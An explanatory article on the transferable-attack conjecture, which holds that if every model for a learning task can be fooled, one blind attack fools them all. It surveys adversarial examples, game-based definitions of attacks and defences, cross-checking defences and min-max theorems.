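# Does every learning task that can be attacked admit one attack that works on all models? The transferable-attack conjecture

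## What is a transferable attack, and what does the conjecture claim?

An adversarial attack is a procedure for finding inputs that make a machine-learning model answer wrongly. Some attacks work only on the model they were designed for. A transferable attack fools many models, including ones the attacker has never had access to. The transferable-attack conjecture is that if attackers can fool each model for a task, then a single attack fools them all. The conjecture dates from 2025 and belongs to machine-learning theory, though it draws heavily on cryptography and has a forerunner in experimental work from 2017.

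### Models, errors and adversarial inputs

A model here is a function that takes an input and returns an answer. An image classifier, for instance, takes a photograph of an animal and returns the animal's name. A training procedure takes many photographs labelled with the correct names and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model names most of them correctly. If training goes well, the model also correctly names most new photographs from the same source. Inputs from that source are called natural inputs, and the model's error is the proportion of natural inputs it answers incorrectly.

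A model with low error does well on natural inputs on average, but it can still fail on inputs chosen to fool it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this in its introduction with a picture of a panda. The classifier labels the original picture, x, correctly. An attacker then changes the pixel values very slightly, and the classifier mislabels the new picture, x̃, although the two look identical to the human eye. If each picture is treated as a list of numbers, the distance ‖x − x̃‖ is tiny. The altered picture is called an adversarial input or, in most of the literature, an adversarial example.

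Such a picture is easiest to find with the model's weights. An attacker who has them can calculate, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering its value slightly would make the model's answer worse, and move every pixel a small step in that direction. This is the fast gradient method. Attacks that use the weights are called white-box attacks. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights and can at most send inputs and read the answers, as when a company offers a model over the internet but keeps its weights private.

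### Why transfer is surprising

Adversarial inputs often transfer, meaning that an input made to fool one model also fools another. Keeping a model's weights private therefore gives less protection than one might hope. An attacker can train a substitute model for the same task, if necessary by querying the target and learning from its answers, then use the substitute's weights to construct adversarial inputs and send them to the target. For this reason, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, call transferability an obstacle to deploying machine-learning models securely.

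Transfer was observed as soon as researchers began studying adversarial inputs to neural networks. In work circulated in 2013 and published in 2014, Christian Szegedy and colleagues constructed adversarial images with one network and tried them on others. The images remained hard for networks with a different number of layers or different training settings. The researchers were most surprised that the images also remained hard for networks trained on a different set of examples.

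In experiments, inputs designed to fool one model also fool others often enough to suggest that the weaknesses come from the task and not only from the individual model. There is no obvious reason why attacks should transfer in this way. Training constrains a model's answers on inputs like those in the training data, and two models can satisfy that constraint equally well while making different mistakes. If two classifiers each have an error of 1 per cent and their mistakes are independent, only about one natural input in ten thousand will fool both. Adversarial inputs are much rarer among possible pictures than ordinary mistakes are among natural ones, so one might expect even less overlap, and expect an attack to fail once the defender retrains the model on fresh data.

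### The hypothesis of 2017 and a counterexample

Tramèr and colleagues turned this suggestion into a testable hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, if two models both have low error on a task and neither is robust (an attacker with the weights can easily fool it), then adversarial inputs made for one model also fool the other. They called the hypothesis pessimistic because it implies that a model can be safe against black-box attacks only if it is also safe against white-box attacks, so keeping the weights private would never help.

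They first found a case in which a form of the hypothesis holds. The task was to tell handwritten 3s from handwritten 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. Their attack needs no model at all. It takes the average of all the 3s, pixel by pixel, and the average of all the 7s, and shifts each image a fixed distance along the difference between the two averages, away from its own class. Let y be +1 for one digit and −1 for the other. Then the change r to an image is

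r = −ε · y · δ / ‖δ‖, where δ = ½ (mean of class +1 − mean of class −1),

and ε is the length of the shift, which Tramèr and colleagues set to 4. People could still read the shifted digits without difficulty, though some images contained a faint ghost of another digit. The models did much worse. The accuracy of a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, fell from 98.2 to 39 per cent, which is worse than guessing. A quadratic model, which also uses products of pairs of pixels, fell from 99.3 to 51 per cent. Of two neural networks, a plain one fell from 99.3 to 43 per cent and a convolutional one, the type usual for images, from 99.9 to 76 per cent.

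Tramèr and colleagues explain these numbers with a theorem about when a shift in the pixels carries over to the richer features that a model computes from them. The theorem applies to models whose final weights line up with the difference between the class averages, as they did in every accurate linear or quadratic model in the experiments. They concluded that attacks transfer between any accurate pair of linear and quadratic classifiers for 3s and 7s. The convolutional network did not meet the theorem's conditions, and the attack damaged it least.

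They then altered the same dataset so that transfer failed. On the original images, adversarial inputs from the fast gradient method transferred between the linear and quadratic models more than 60 per cent of the time. For the altered version, they allowed pixels to take negative values and planted a signal in two pixels at the centre of each image. The two pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. This is an exclusive-or (XOR) pattern, and no weighted sum of the two pixels can separate the digits by it. The linear model therefore could not use the signal and still classified images by the shape of the digit. The quadratic model can multiply the two pixels, and the sign of the product identifies the digit perfectly.

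Both models remained easy to fool. The fast gradient method still worked on the linear model, and changing the signs at the centre worked on the quadratic one, but neither attack had any effect on the other model. Two accurate but fragile models for the same task therefore need not share a weakness, so the hypothesis is false in general.

This dataset is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any real dataset behaves the same way. The XOR example shows that an attack made for one model can fail on another, but it does not rule out a different attack that fools both. In this task, the attacker can fool both models by making both changes to the same image. The later conjecture concerns whether a task admits *some* attack that transfers, not whether a *given* attack does, so the XOR example does not refute it.

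### Bringing in resources

The conjecture needs a limit on which models count. If the task is to match photographs to names, one possible function gives the correct name every time, and no input fools it. Without limits on data or computation, no task would let attackers fool every model, and the conjecture would be true only because it applied to nothing. It becomes a real question when "every model" means every model that a defender could build within fixed limits on data and computation. The attacker needs limits too, since an attack that takes too long to run is not a practical threat.

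*Unified Taxonomy in AI Safety*, a 2024 workshop paper, set out a framework for classification in which two players with limited time compete. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Gluch, Turan and colleagues (2024) developed the framework and defined a transferable attack using a game. An attacker who has not seen any model sends a batch of inputs to a defender, which answers them. The attacker wins if many of the answers are wrong and the defender cannot tell the inputs from natural ones. An attack is transferable if it wins against every defender within the time budget.

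The game restricts the attacker differently from the panda example, where the altered picture has to stay close to an original. In the game, the inputs don't need an original, but they have to pass as natural under any test the defender has the compute to run. The defender can attach a one-bit flag to an input that looks suspicious, and a successful attack must be flagged about as rarely as natural inputs are. Without this rule, the attacker could send inputs far from anything in the training data, and the defender could reject them. The rule also makes transferable attacks look hard to construct, as Gluch and colleagues point out, because one would expect inputs that are harder to answer to be easier to recognise as unusual. They nevertheless constructed a task that has such an attack, using encryption.

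Gluch and colleagues measured budgets by running time in their first version, but used circuit size in the version they presented in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. A Boolean circuit is a computation written as a fixed network of gates, each of which takes one or two bits and outputs one bit. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. The circuit size is the number of gates. Any time-limited computation on inputs of a fixed length has an equivalent circuit, and longer computations generally need larger circuits. A defender's circuit has to cover everything the defender does, from training a model to answering the attacker's inputs. Reading training data takes gates too, so a limit on circuit size also limits how much data a party can use.

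The paper's main theorem is that every learning task for which training can succeed has at least one of a transferable attack, an adversarial defence and a watermark. A learning task is, roughly, a source of natural inputs and a rule for which answers are correct. An adversarial defence is an accurate model with a way of flagging suspected attacks, so that no attacker within the budget can cause many errors without being flagged. A watermark is a set of hidden test inputs that a model's trainer can use to prove ownership. Someone who has copied the model cannot recognise these inputs and answers them wrongly, while someone who has put comparable effort into training a separate model answers them correctly.

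A watermark is therefore also an attack, but it does not work on every model. The theorem allows for tasks that have only a watermark. On such tasks, each model might be open to some attack even though no single attack works on all of them. The conjecture is, roughly, that no such tasks exist.

### The conjecture

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, which Gluch and Goldwasser posted on 28 April 2025, appears to be the first paper to state the conjecture in its general form. It conjectures that every learning task that has an adversarial attack also has a transferable one. Gluch and Goldwasser called this a "somewhat unintuitive conjecture", since intuition suggests that most attacks should not transfer. They proposed it because, to their knowledge, nobody had constructed a learning task that has only non-transferable attacks, at least under a definition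 that properly limits each party's resources.

If the conjecture is true, every learning task is either defensible or fundamentally vulnerable, and on a vulnerable task a defender gains nothing by switching to another model that uses the same computing resources. Gluch and Goldwasser add that people would also be open to adversarial attack on such tasks if they are, in effect, learners with limited resources. Earlier experiments had produced images that fool people who see them only briefly.

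The same paper refutes one reading of the conjecture, with data instead of computation as the resource. Gluch and Goldwasser describe a task on which an efficient attack fools every model trained on K samples, but no such attack transfers to models trained on slightly more, K plus a number of samples proportional to √K. This counts against the conjecture only if a transferable attack has to fool models somewhat stronger than those it was known to defeat. They thought it more natural to require transfer only between models with equal resources. They left that version open and suggested that the methods behind the theorem on watermarks, defences and transferable attacks might help to prove it.

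In the abstract of an October 2025 talk at MIT, Gluch presented that theorem as an explanation of why adversarial examples often transfer between language models. However, transferable attacks are only one of the theorem's three possibilities, and the theorem does not by itself show that language-model tasks fall under that one. The abstract does not include the conjecture.

The conjecture is that if every model a defender with given resources can build for a learning task can be fooled by some attack, then a single attack, run without seeing any model, fools them all. For classification tasks, in which every input has exactly one correct answer, Gluch and colleagues proved a partial result, that a task with neither a defence nor a watermark must have a transferable attack. The defences and watermarks in their theorem involve a slightly more than quadratic gap in computation, so a party with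 a circuit of a million gates faces opponents with fewer than a thousand. The counterexample with √K extra samples is a generative task, in which an input may have many correct answers, so it does not apply to classification.

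## How is the conjecture stated precisely?

To make the phrases "every model" and "a single attack" in the conjecture precise, we have to specify what a task is, what each party sees and how large each party may be. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2026) gives the fullest set of definitions. It revises the game that Gluch and colleagues introduced earlier and extends it to generative tasks.

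### Learning tasks

A task needs a rule h for correct answers, where h(x, y) is 0 if y is a valid answer to the input x and 1 if it is not. This covers both classification and generative tasks. A task also needs a distribution D, which produces natural inputs, each with a valid answer. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss define a learning task as a probability distribution over pairs (D, h), rather than a single pair. All parties know this distribution over pairs. The game starts by drawing one pair at random, and the parties can learn about that pair only by drawing samples from D.

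A simple task shows why the draw matters. The inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1, all equally likely, and the correct answer is 1 if the number is at least k and 0 if it is smaller. When k is random, a learner has to narrow it down from labelled examples. If k were fixed, a circuit could have k built in, compare each input with it using a number of gates roughly proportional to n, and always be right. The definitions cover all circuits, whether or not anyone could find them, so this circuit would count as a defender and no attack could fool it. The same problem would arise for any fixed rule that fits into a small circuit.

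Tasks built on encryption also need a random key. They are hard only for parties without the secret key, and if the key were fixed, some small circuit would have it built in. With a random key, one can say that every circuit below a given size fails on average over the choice of key.

The task must also be learnable. For an error bound ε and a failure probability δ, some circuit of size S_L must turn samples into a model f such that

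Pr[err(f) < ε] ≥ 1 − δ, where err(f) = Pr[h(x, f(x)) = 1] for a natural input x.

This is close to the standard notion of learnability, called PAC (probably approximately correct), in which a learner is efficient if it runs in time polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ. That criterion is too coarse here because Gluch and colleagues needed to distinguish a party of size S from one of size √S, and if one of these is polynomial, so is the other.

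Without learnability, the conjecture would hold trivially. If no defender within the budget could answer natural inputs well, an attacker could just send natural inputs. Every defender would make many mistakes, and none could distinguish the attack from natural inputs.

### The transferable attack

In a transferable attack, the attacker is a circuit of size S_A that draws samples and computes a batch of q inputs, x₁ to x_q, without having seen any model. The defender, a circuit of size S_B, then receives the batch, draws its own samples and returns an answer yᵢ and a flag rᵢ for each input. The defender may train after receiving the batch, so the attack must succeed even against defenders that fit a model to those inputs.

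The error on the batch is the average of the h(xᵢ, yᵢ), and the flag rate is the average of the rᵢ. For every defender of size S_B, the attack must satisfy two conditions:

- Transferability: E[error on the attacker's batch] ≥ e_A.
- Indistinguishability: |E[flag rate on the attacker's batch] − E[flag rate on a natural batch]| < g_A.

Here E is the average over the draw of the pair, the samples and all random choices. e_A is the least error the attack must cause, and g_A limits the gap in flag rates.

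Either condition is easy to meet without the other. An attacker who forwards natural inputs satisfies indistinguishability perfectly. For an example of transferability alone, suppose that every natural input begins with a 0 and that its correct answer is its last bit. A coin toss at the start of the game decides the correct answer for each input that begins with a 1, and no sample reveals it. An attacker who sends inputs beginning with 1 makes every defender wrong half the time, but a defender can easily distinguish these inputs from natural ones by checking the first bit.

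An attacker that mixes the two tricks partly succeeds. If it sends an input with a leading 1 one time in five and a natural input otherwise, every defender errs on at least 10 per cent of inputs, and no defender's flag rates differ by more than 20 percentage points. An attack that causes 10 per cent error is therefore unremarkable if g_A is above 0.2. An attack is impressive when e_A is large compared with both g_A and the error on natural inputs. In one version of the theorem that Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss prove for classification, e_A is 10ε and g_A is ε. With ε = 0.01, defenders err on at least 10 per cent of the attacker's inputs, and their flag rates differ by less than one percentage point.

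The paper's informal summary, that defenders answer the batch "mostly incorrectly", is too strong for this result. With two possible answers, a defender can toss a coin, so no attack can force an average error above 50 per cent.

### The adversarial defence

In an adversarial defence, the defender speaks first and the exchange has three steps:

1. The defender draws samples, trains, and publishes a model f and a distinguishing rule R. It keeps a private random string.
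2. The attacker studies f and R in full, draws samples of its own and sends a batch of inputs.
3. The defender answers each input with f and flags it with R, run with the private string.

The private string works like a cryptographic key, where the method is public and only the key is secret. If attackers knew the string, they could compute the flags themselves and keep only inputs that the rule would treat like natural ones.

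The published model must be accurate, in the same sense as for learnability. In addition, at least one of two conditions must hold for every attacker of size S_A:

- Robustness: E[error of f on the attacker's batch] < e_D.
- Distinguishability: E|flag rate on the attacker's batch − flag rate on a natural batch| ≥ g_D.

In the second condition, each flag rate is an average over batches for one pair, model and private string. The outer E averages the size of the gap between the flag rates over those three. A rule therefore counts even if it flags attacks more often than natural inputs under some private strings and less often under others. The rule only has to distinguish the two sources of inputs, so a flag need not mean "suspicious" every time.

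The defender commits to f before seeing the attacker's inputs and cannot change its answers afterwards. (An active defence, for which Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss have a separate definition, may compute new ones.)

### Batch size

The batch size q affects how easily a defender can detect an attack. An attack that works for a batch of 100 also works for a batch of 10, since the attacker can send ten of the hundred inputs at random. But one that works for 10 may fail for 100, because a defender may notice a pattern across 100 inputs that isn't visible in any ten of them. Shafi Goldwasser and others showed in 2020, under a slightly different definition, that defending against arbitrary inputs requires large batches.

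With large batches, the two games also differ in what a defender can detect. A defender facing a transferable attack sees the whole batch before it sets any flag, so it can notice, for example, that all the inputs are copies of one another. The published rule in an adversarial defence is applied to each input separately and would miss this. The difference disappears for a batch of one, where the expected error is the probability of a wrong answer and the flag rate is the probability of a flag. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss state all their results for that case, although most of their constructions also work for larger batches.

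### Three readings of the premise

The conjecture is that a task with an adversarial attack also has a transferable one. The premise can mean that attackers can fool some accurate model, every accurate model, or every accurate model without being detected. The conjecture is plausible only under the third reading.

If one vulnerable model were enough, almost every task would count as attackable, and the conjecture would be false. In the number task, reversing an accurate model's answers on all multiples of 1,000 raises its error by at most about 0.1 percentage points, but anyone who inspects the altered model can make it fail every time. The task still has no transferable attack, because a defender with enough samples knows k up to a narrow range, answers correctly outside that range and flags every number inside it.

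Suppose instead that attackers must be able to fool every accurate model, whether or not the model detects the attack. Then the task with the leading bit qualifies, because no model of limited size can predict the coin tosses. But it has no transferable attack, because a defender can flag every leading 1 and answer all other inputs correctly. The conjecture would again be false, for a reason that has little to do with transfer.

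The remaining reading is that whatever accurate model and distinguishing rule a defender publishes, some attacker within the size bound causes many errors and leaves the flag rate nearly unchanged. This is exactly the statement that the task has no adversarial defence. Let S be the size of one party and S^(1/ρ) the size of its opponents, where ρ is at least 1. Apart from constant factors, the conjecture for a learnable task is then:

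**If** ∀ B of size S with an accurate model, ∃ A of size S^(1/ρ) that fools B undetected,

**then** ∃ A\* of size S such that, ∀ B of size S^(1/ρ), A\* fools B undetected.

In the first line, A may depend on B and sees what B has published, whereas in the second, A\* is chosen before B and sees nothing. The conjecture is equivalent to the dichotomy that every learnable task has a transferable attack or an adversarial defence.

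In the premise, small attackers beat large defenders, while in the conclusion a large attacker beats small defenders. When ρ = 1, the two classes of defenders have the same size, and the formula matches the everyday wording of the conjecture. When ρ = 2, the gap is quadratic, and the transferable attack need not fool the large defenders in the premise.

The premise also requires attacks that do more damage and are better concealed than the attack in the conclusion. In the version of the theorem quoted above, a defence has e_D = 25ε and g_D = ε²/2. With ε = 0.01, the premise is that attackers can push every accurate model to at least 25 per cent error while changing its flag rate by less than 0.005 percentage points. The conclusion is that there is a transferable attack that causes 10 per cent error and changes flag rates by less than one percentage point. A task on which attackers do moderately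 well against every model might satisfy neither the premise nor the conclusion, and would then count as having a defence.

### The definitions of 2025 and 2026

The answer to the conjecture depends on what counts as a defence, and the two papers draw that line in different places.

| | Gluch and colleagues, 2025 | Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker sees | the model | the model and the distinguishing rule |
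| Flags | one for the whole batch | one for each input |
| Natural inputs | must usually pass without a flag | may receive flags at any rate |
| Attacks | must rarely cause error above 7ε without a flag | must cause little error or change the flag rate |

The older definition is closer to a practical filter, since a filter that stops half of all legitimate users is of little use. The formal version replaces "usually" and "rarely" with two probabilities, c and s. A natural batch must pass unflagged with probability at least c, and an attacker may achieve high error without being flagged with probability at most s. Requiring s to be smaller than c excludes a defender who flags batches by tossing a coin, because that defender would let natural and harmful batches through equally often.

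The main theorem of Gluch and colleagues uses c = 13/24 and s = 11/24. With these values, a defence may flag up to 46 per cent of natural batches, whereas the informal definition allows none, so the result is considerably weaker than its summary suggests.

Under the newer definition, a rule that flags 50 per cent of natural inputs and 51 per cent of an attacker's can be part of a defence. The defender would have to watch on the order of ten thousand inputs to notice that difference, and hundreds of millions if the gap were 0.005 percentage points with rates still near one half. Allowing such small gaps makes it easier for a task to count as defensible, and so makes the dichotomy easier to prove. Publishing the rule has the opposite effect, because it gives the attacker more information.

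For batches of one, an older defence can be turned into a newer one, and Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss calculate how much this weakens the guarantee. Natural inputs are flagged with probability at most 11/24, so an attacker whose flag rate is within g of the natural rate is flagged with probability at most 11/24 + g. The attacker gets a wrong answer without a flag with probability at most 11/24. The total probability of a wrong answer is therefore at most 22/24 + g, or about 92 per cent when g is small. This guarantees almost no robustness, since a coin toss between two answers is wrong only half the time.

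The informal statements are imprecise about sizes too. In the informal definition of 2025, a transferable attack has to fool defenders as large as the attacker, whereas the formal definition sets the defenders' size separately. This difference matters for the paper's encryption example, where the attacker is smaller than the defenders. The informal main theorem also assumes a task that circuits of size S can learn, while the formal theorem requires a much smaller learner, of size about √S/log S.

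In the formal theorem of 2026, an attack of size proportional to S faces defenders of size √S/log S. A defence of size proportional to S, plus the gates needed to evaluate the model, faces attackers of size 3√S/(4 log S), and a circuit of size √S/(4 log S) must be able to learn the task. If S is a million and the logarithm is to base 2, the three smaller sizes are about 50, 38 and 13 gates. No interesting computation fits into 13 gates, so the theorem is meaningful only for much larger S.

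The two papers also differ in how they measure the fraction of input lengths n at which an attack or defence must work. Gluch and colleagues use a lower limit (lim inf), while Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss use an upper limit (lim sup). If attacks exist for one long stretch of lengths, defences for the next, much longer stretch, and so on, the lower limit can be zero for both, even though one of them exists at every length. With the upper limit, whenever one of them exists at every length, at least one must reach a frequency of one half. The newer definition therefore ensures that "an attack or a defence at each length" implies "an attack or a defence for the task".

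### Small changes to natural inputs

Most research on adversarial inputs uses a different formalisation, in which the attacker starts from a natural input x with label y and may move it by at most a distance t. A model's robust risk is the probability that some input within that distance gets a label other than y. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) adds a detector, which may reject an input instead of labelling it. The detector succeeds on x if it labels x correctly and, for every other input within distance t of x, either rejects it or labels it correctly.

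Tramèr proves that the option to reject inputs helps very little if computation is unlimited, even though rejecting looks easier than answering correctly. Given a detector that works at distance t, one can build a classifier that works at distance t/2 with no greater robust risk. The classifier runs the detector on the altered input x̂ and returns its label if there is one. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches for any input within t/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts, and returns that input's label. The search always succeeds, because the original x is within t/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is within t/2 + t/2 = t of x, and every label the detector gives within that distance is correct.

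The converse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust at distance t/2, one can build a detector for distance t by rejecting any input within t/2 of another input that the classifier labels differently.

Tramèr used the result to check published claims. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, a detector with 90 per cent robust accuracy at distance 8/255 would imply that a classifier could reach 90 per cent at 4/255, when the best known result at the time was about 79 per cent. Of 14 published detectors, 12 had claimed results that implied classifiers far more robust than any then known, and later tests broke many of these detectors completely.

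The theorem does not apply to the game. Its classifier has to search through nearby inputs, which is usually intractable, so the proof does not cover parties of limited size, and Tramèr notes that it cannot carry over hardness results that rest on cryptography. The game also has no distance limit for the theorem to halve, since attackers may send any input. In the task with the leading bit, a single gate can detect an attack that is impossible to answer correctly. The flags in the conjecture would add little if detection were always nearly as hard as correct classification.

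The small-change formalisation has a practical advantage over the game. A slightly altered image of a panda still shows a panda, so the original image supplies the correct label, whereas the game needs a rule h that labels every possible input, including ones that no natural source would produce. But the small-change formalisation leaves out the limit on computation. It also leaves out transfer, because robust risk is defined for one model and the worst input is chosen after that model is known.

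### A game against a whole class of models

Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, keep the small changes but define an attack on many models at once. Their attacker cannot query the target. The attacker knows only a class F that contains it, such as all networks of a certain architecture, and has data similar to the target's training data. A generator g takes a labelled example (x, y) and a random seed z and returns an altered input within distance t of x. The attacker looks for the generator that achieves

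max over g, min over f in F, of E[loss(f(g(x, y, z)), y)],

where the loss measures how badly f does on the altered input. The best generator is the one that does most damage to whichever model in F resists it best.

Under certain assumptions, Bose and colleagues prove that the maximum and minimum can change places:

min over f, max over g = max over g, min over f.

The left side is large if every model has a high average loss against a generator designed for it, and the right side is large if a single generator gives every model a high average loss. The equation is therefore a version of the conjecture for average loss instead of errors, and its two sides are exactly equal.

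The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The generator may be any function, however hard to compute, and the class F must be convex, meaning that a weighted average of two models in F is also in F. The class of all functions is convex, as is the class of linear models with fixed features, but the class of neural networks with a fixed architecture is not. For linear models with two classes, Bose and colleagues work out the best generator when the attacker may change each pixel by at most t. It moves every input of a class by the same amount towards the other class, much like the shift between the average 3 and the average 7 that Tramèr and colleagues used in 2017.

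For neural networks, they trained a generator and a classifier against each other and tested the attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attacks improved on earlier methods by an average of 29.9 per cent against ordinary models and 47.2 per cent against models trained to be robust. So the game is a useful way to build attacks even where the theorem does not apply.

The formula does not include the option of flagging an input. Bose and colleagues point out that no player in their game has to tell generated inputs from real ones, and that the distance limit is the only restriction on the attacker. A generator could therefore win even if it left a mark on every image that a simple filter would catch, or if it used a computation that no real attacker could carry out. The conjecture allows neither kind of win.

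## If every model can be fooled, why might no single attack fool them all?

The conjecture says that if every model for a learning task can be fooled by some attack, then a single attack fools them all. This doesn't follow from logic alone, because the attack that works may differ from model to model, just as every lock can have a key without one key opening every lock. The converse always holds, since an attack that fools every model also fools each one. So if the conjecture is true, it must be because of something particular to learning tasks.

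The same distinction applies to defenders. If a task has no transferable attack, then for every attack there is some defender that withstands it, but different attacks may require different defenders. An adversarial defence is a single defender that withstands every attack. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss therefore stress that transferable attacks and adversarial defences are not negations of one another, and a task could in principle have neither.

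### N models with one mistake each

A small example shows how the exchange can fail. A task has a million equally likely natural inputs, and the correct answer to each is either yes or no. The defender can choose among N models, numbered 1 to N, and model i answers every input correctly except input i. These N inputs look like any others, and for now the defender cannot flag any inputs.

Every model can be attacked, because an attacker who sees the published model can send the input with the same number and fool it every time. An attacker who has not seen the model has to guess, because each input fools only one of the N models. Transfer fails more completely here than in the altered digit images of Tramèr and colleagues, where an attacker could fool both models by making both changes to the same image.

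The blind attacker can pick one of the N inputs at random, which fools each model with probability 1/N. No method guarantees a higher probability, because if the defender picks a model at random, the attacker's input will fool it only one time in N.

| Attacker's chance of causing an error | N = 2 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the published model | 100% | 100% |
| Picks an input blind, against one model | 50% | 1% |
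| Sends any of the N inputs, against a majority vote | 50% | 0% |

The last row is for a defender who can run several models and give the most common answer. Any three of the 100 models are enough, because no input fools more than one of them and the other two outvote the fooled model. With two models, the vote is tied on inputs 1 and 2, and the defender has to toss a coin.

When N = 2, the random attack reaches the 50 per cent ceiling for tasks with two possible answers, even though no fixed input works, but it almost never succeeds when N = 100.

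The majority vote also limits what the example proves, because a vote of three models is itself a model, and it makes no mistakes. The premise that every model can be fooled therefore holds only if the defender has the resources for one model but not three. The formal version of the conjecture ignores constant factors, so this threefold difference would not count.

Outside such examples, voting is a much weaker defence, because models share mistakes. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) lists several published defences that combine models, all of which were defeated by later attacks. The paper instead proposes picking one model at random for each input. If an input fools two of three models, a vote is always wrong, but a random pick is right a third of the time.

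### A private cross-check

Now suppose the defender can flag inputs. It publishes model i, secretly picks another model j, and flags every input on which the two disagree. The attacker knows the defender makes this comparison but doesn't know which model j is.

The defender now flags the tailored attack, because model i still answers input i wrongly but model j answers it correctly. Only inputs i and j make the two models disagree, so the defender flags just two in a million natural inputs. Mixing in natural inputs does not help the attacker, because it lowers errors and flags in the same proportion. The task therefore has an adversarial defence. It works even for N = 2, where a vote fails, because the defender can flag a disagreement without knowing which model is wrong.

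The conjecture survives this example, because its premise requires attackers to fool every accurate model undetected, and here they cannot.

Secrecy makes no difference in this case because no input fools two models, but it matters once mistakes overlap. Suppose each pair of models has an input that fools exactly those two. An attacker who knows that the defender is comparing models 3 and 8 can send the input that fools both. The models then agree on the wrong answer, so the input isn't flagged. If there are 100 models and the attacker knows only that model 3 is being used, it has to guess the other one and avoids the flag one time in 99.

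The idea applies to any classification task. Let f be the published model and g the private one. If f answers an input wrongly, then either g is wrong as well or the two disagree. On the attacker's inputs, therefore,

error of f ≤ rate of disagreement between f and g + error of g.

For example, if f and g each err on 1 per cent of natural inputs, they disagree on at most 2 per cent of them. An attacker who keeps the flag rate within one percentage point of the natural rate can cause disagreement on at most 3 per cent of the attack inputs. If g errs on at most 5 per cent of the attack inputs, f errs on at most 8 per cent of them.

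The assumption about g may fail. The attacker cannot tailor its inputs to a model it has not seen, but inputs made for f may still fool g, as happens when attacks transfer. The cross-check is therefore useful when the defender can find a private model that resists attacks made by someone who has not seen it.

A private defender may also withstand an attack by recognising the inputs rather than answering them correctly. To cover both possibilities, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss have the defender toss a private coin before the attacker moves. Depending on the result, the defender flags either the inputs that the private defender would flag or those on which the answers disagree. Each check is used only half the time, which halves the difference in flag rates it produces.

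### When two different answers are both correct

The cross-check depends on each input having one correct answer. If the task is to translate a sentence, two good models will word almost every translation differently. They might disagree on every input, whether it is natural or comes from the attacker. The flag rate is then 100 per cent in both cases, so it can't distinguish an attack from natural inputs. The inequality above still holds, but it only guarantees that the error of f is at most 100 per cent.

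To replace the comparison, the defender would need a way to check whether an answer is valid. Some tasks allow this, such as naming a prime factor of a number, where the defender can check by dividing. In general, though, the defender learns which answers are valid only from samples, and each sample gives one valid answer without showing which others would be acceptable. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss use this to construct a generative task that, under cryptographic assumptions, has neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence at slightly less than a quadratic gap.

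### The min-max theorem

In the example with N models, picking an input at random gave the attacker some success against every model, which no fixed input could do. John von Neumann's min-max theorem of 1928 generalizes this to finite zero-sum games, in which two players each choose from a finite list of options and whatever one gains the other loses. A player's mixed strategy is the set of probabilities with which it picks each option. *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* (Lipton and Young, 1994) formulates the theorem as a guarantee that a player suffers no disadvantage from playing first and revealing its mixed strategy, as long as the option it draws stays secret.

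Let M(i, j) be the probability that attack i fools model j. The attacker chooses probabilities p(i), and the defender chooses probabilities q(j). The theorem is that

max over p, min over j, of Σᵢ p(i) M(i, j) = min over q, max over i, of Σⱼ q(j) M(i, j).

On the left, the attacker commits to a mixture and the defender then picks the model it fools least often. On the right, the defender commits first. Both sides equal a number called the value of the game, which is 1/N in the example. If neither player could randomize, the left side would be 0, because every input fails to fool some model, and the right side would be 1, because every model has an input that fools it.

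The theorem therefore allows the quantifiers to be swapped, but it requires more than that each model can be fooled on its own. If for every *mixture* of models some attack succeeds with probability at least v, then a single mixture of attacks succeeds with probability at least v against every model. In the example, each model has an attack that always beats it, but no attack beats the even mixture of models with probability greater than 1/N, so the theorem guarantees a success probability of only 1/N.

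*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with small changes to natural inputs. Inputs are points on a line. Half lie at 0 and have the label −1. A quarter lie at −1 and a quarter at +1, both with the label +1. The attacker may move each point by at most 1. The defender has two classifiers. One gives the label +1 only to points left of −½, the other only to points right of +½, and each misclassifies a quarter of the unaltered inputs.

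An attacker who sees which classifier is in use can make it wrong every time by moving the outer points to 0 and the points at 0 to the side where the classifier answers +1. If the defender chooses between the classifiers by coin toss, no attack causes more than 75 per cent error. If the attacker goes first and always moves the points at 0 to the right, the defender can use the left-hand classifier and err on only 50 per cent. But if the attacker chooses the direction by coin toss, either classifier errs on 75 per cent. So when both sides choose at random, the error is 75 per cent whichever side goes first.

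Meunier and colleagues prove the same equality for small-change attacks in general, under mild conditions on the loss. Their proof does not need the convex class that Bose and colleagues assumed, because a defender who picks a model at random automatically obtains averages of models. However, Meunier and colleagues do not limit computation or let the defender flag inputs.

Random choice is also hard to avoid. Pinot and colleagues prove that if the attacker is penalized even slightly for altering inputs, then for any fixed classifier and fixed attack, one side can always do better by changing. They conclude that an attack that works on all classifiers is never the best attack on any of them. This does not contradict the conjecture, which requires less damage from the transferable attack than it assumes from the tailored ones.

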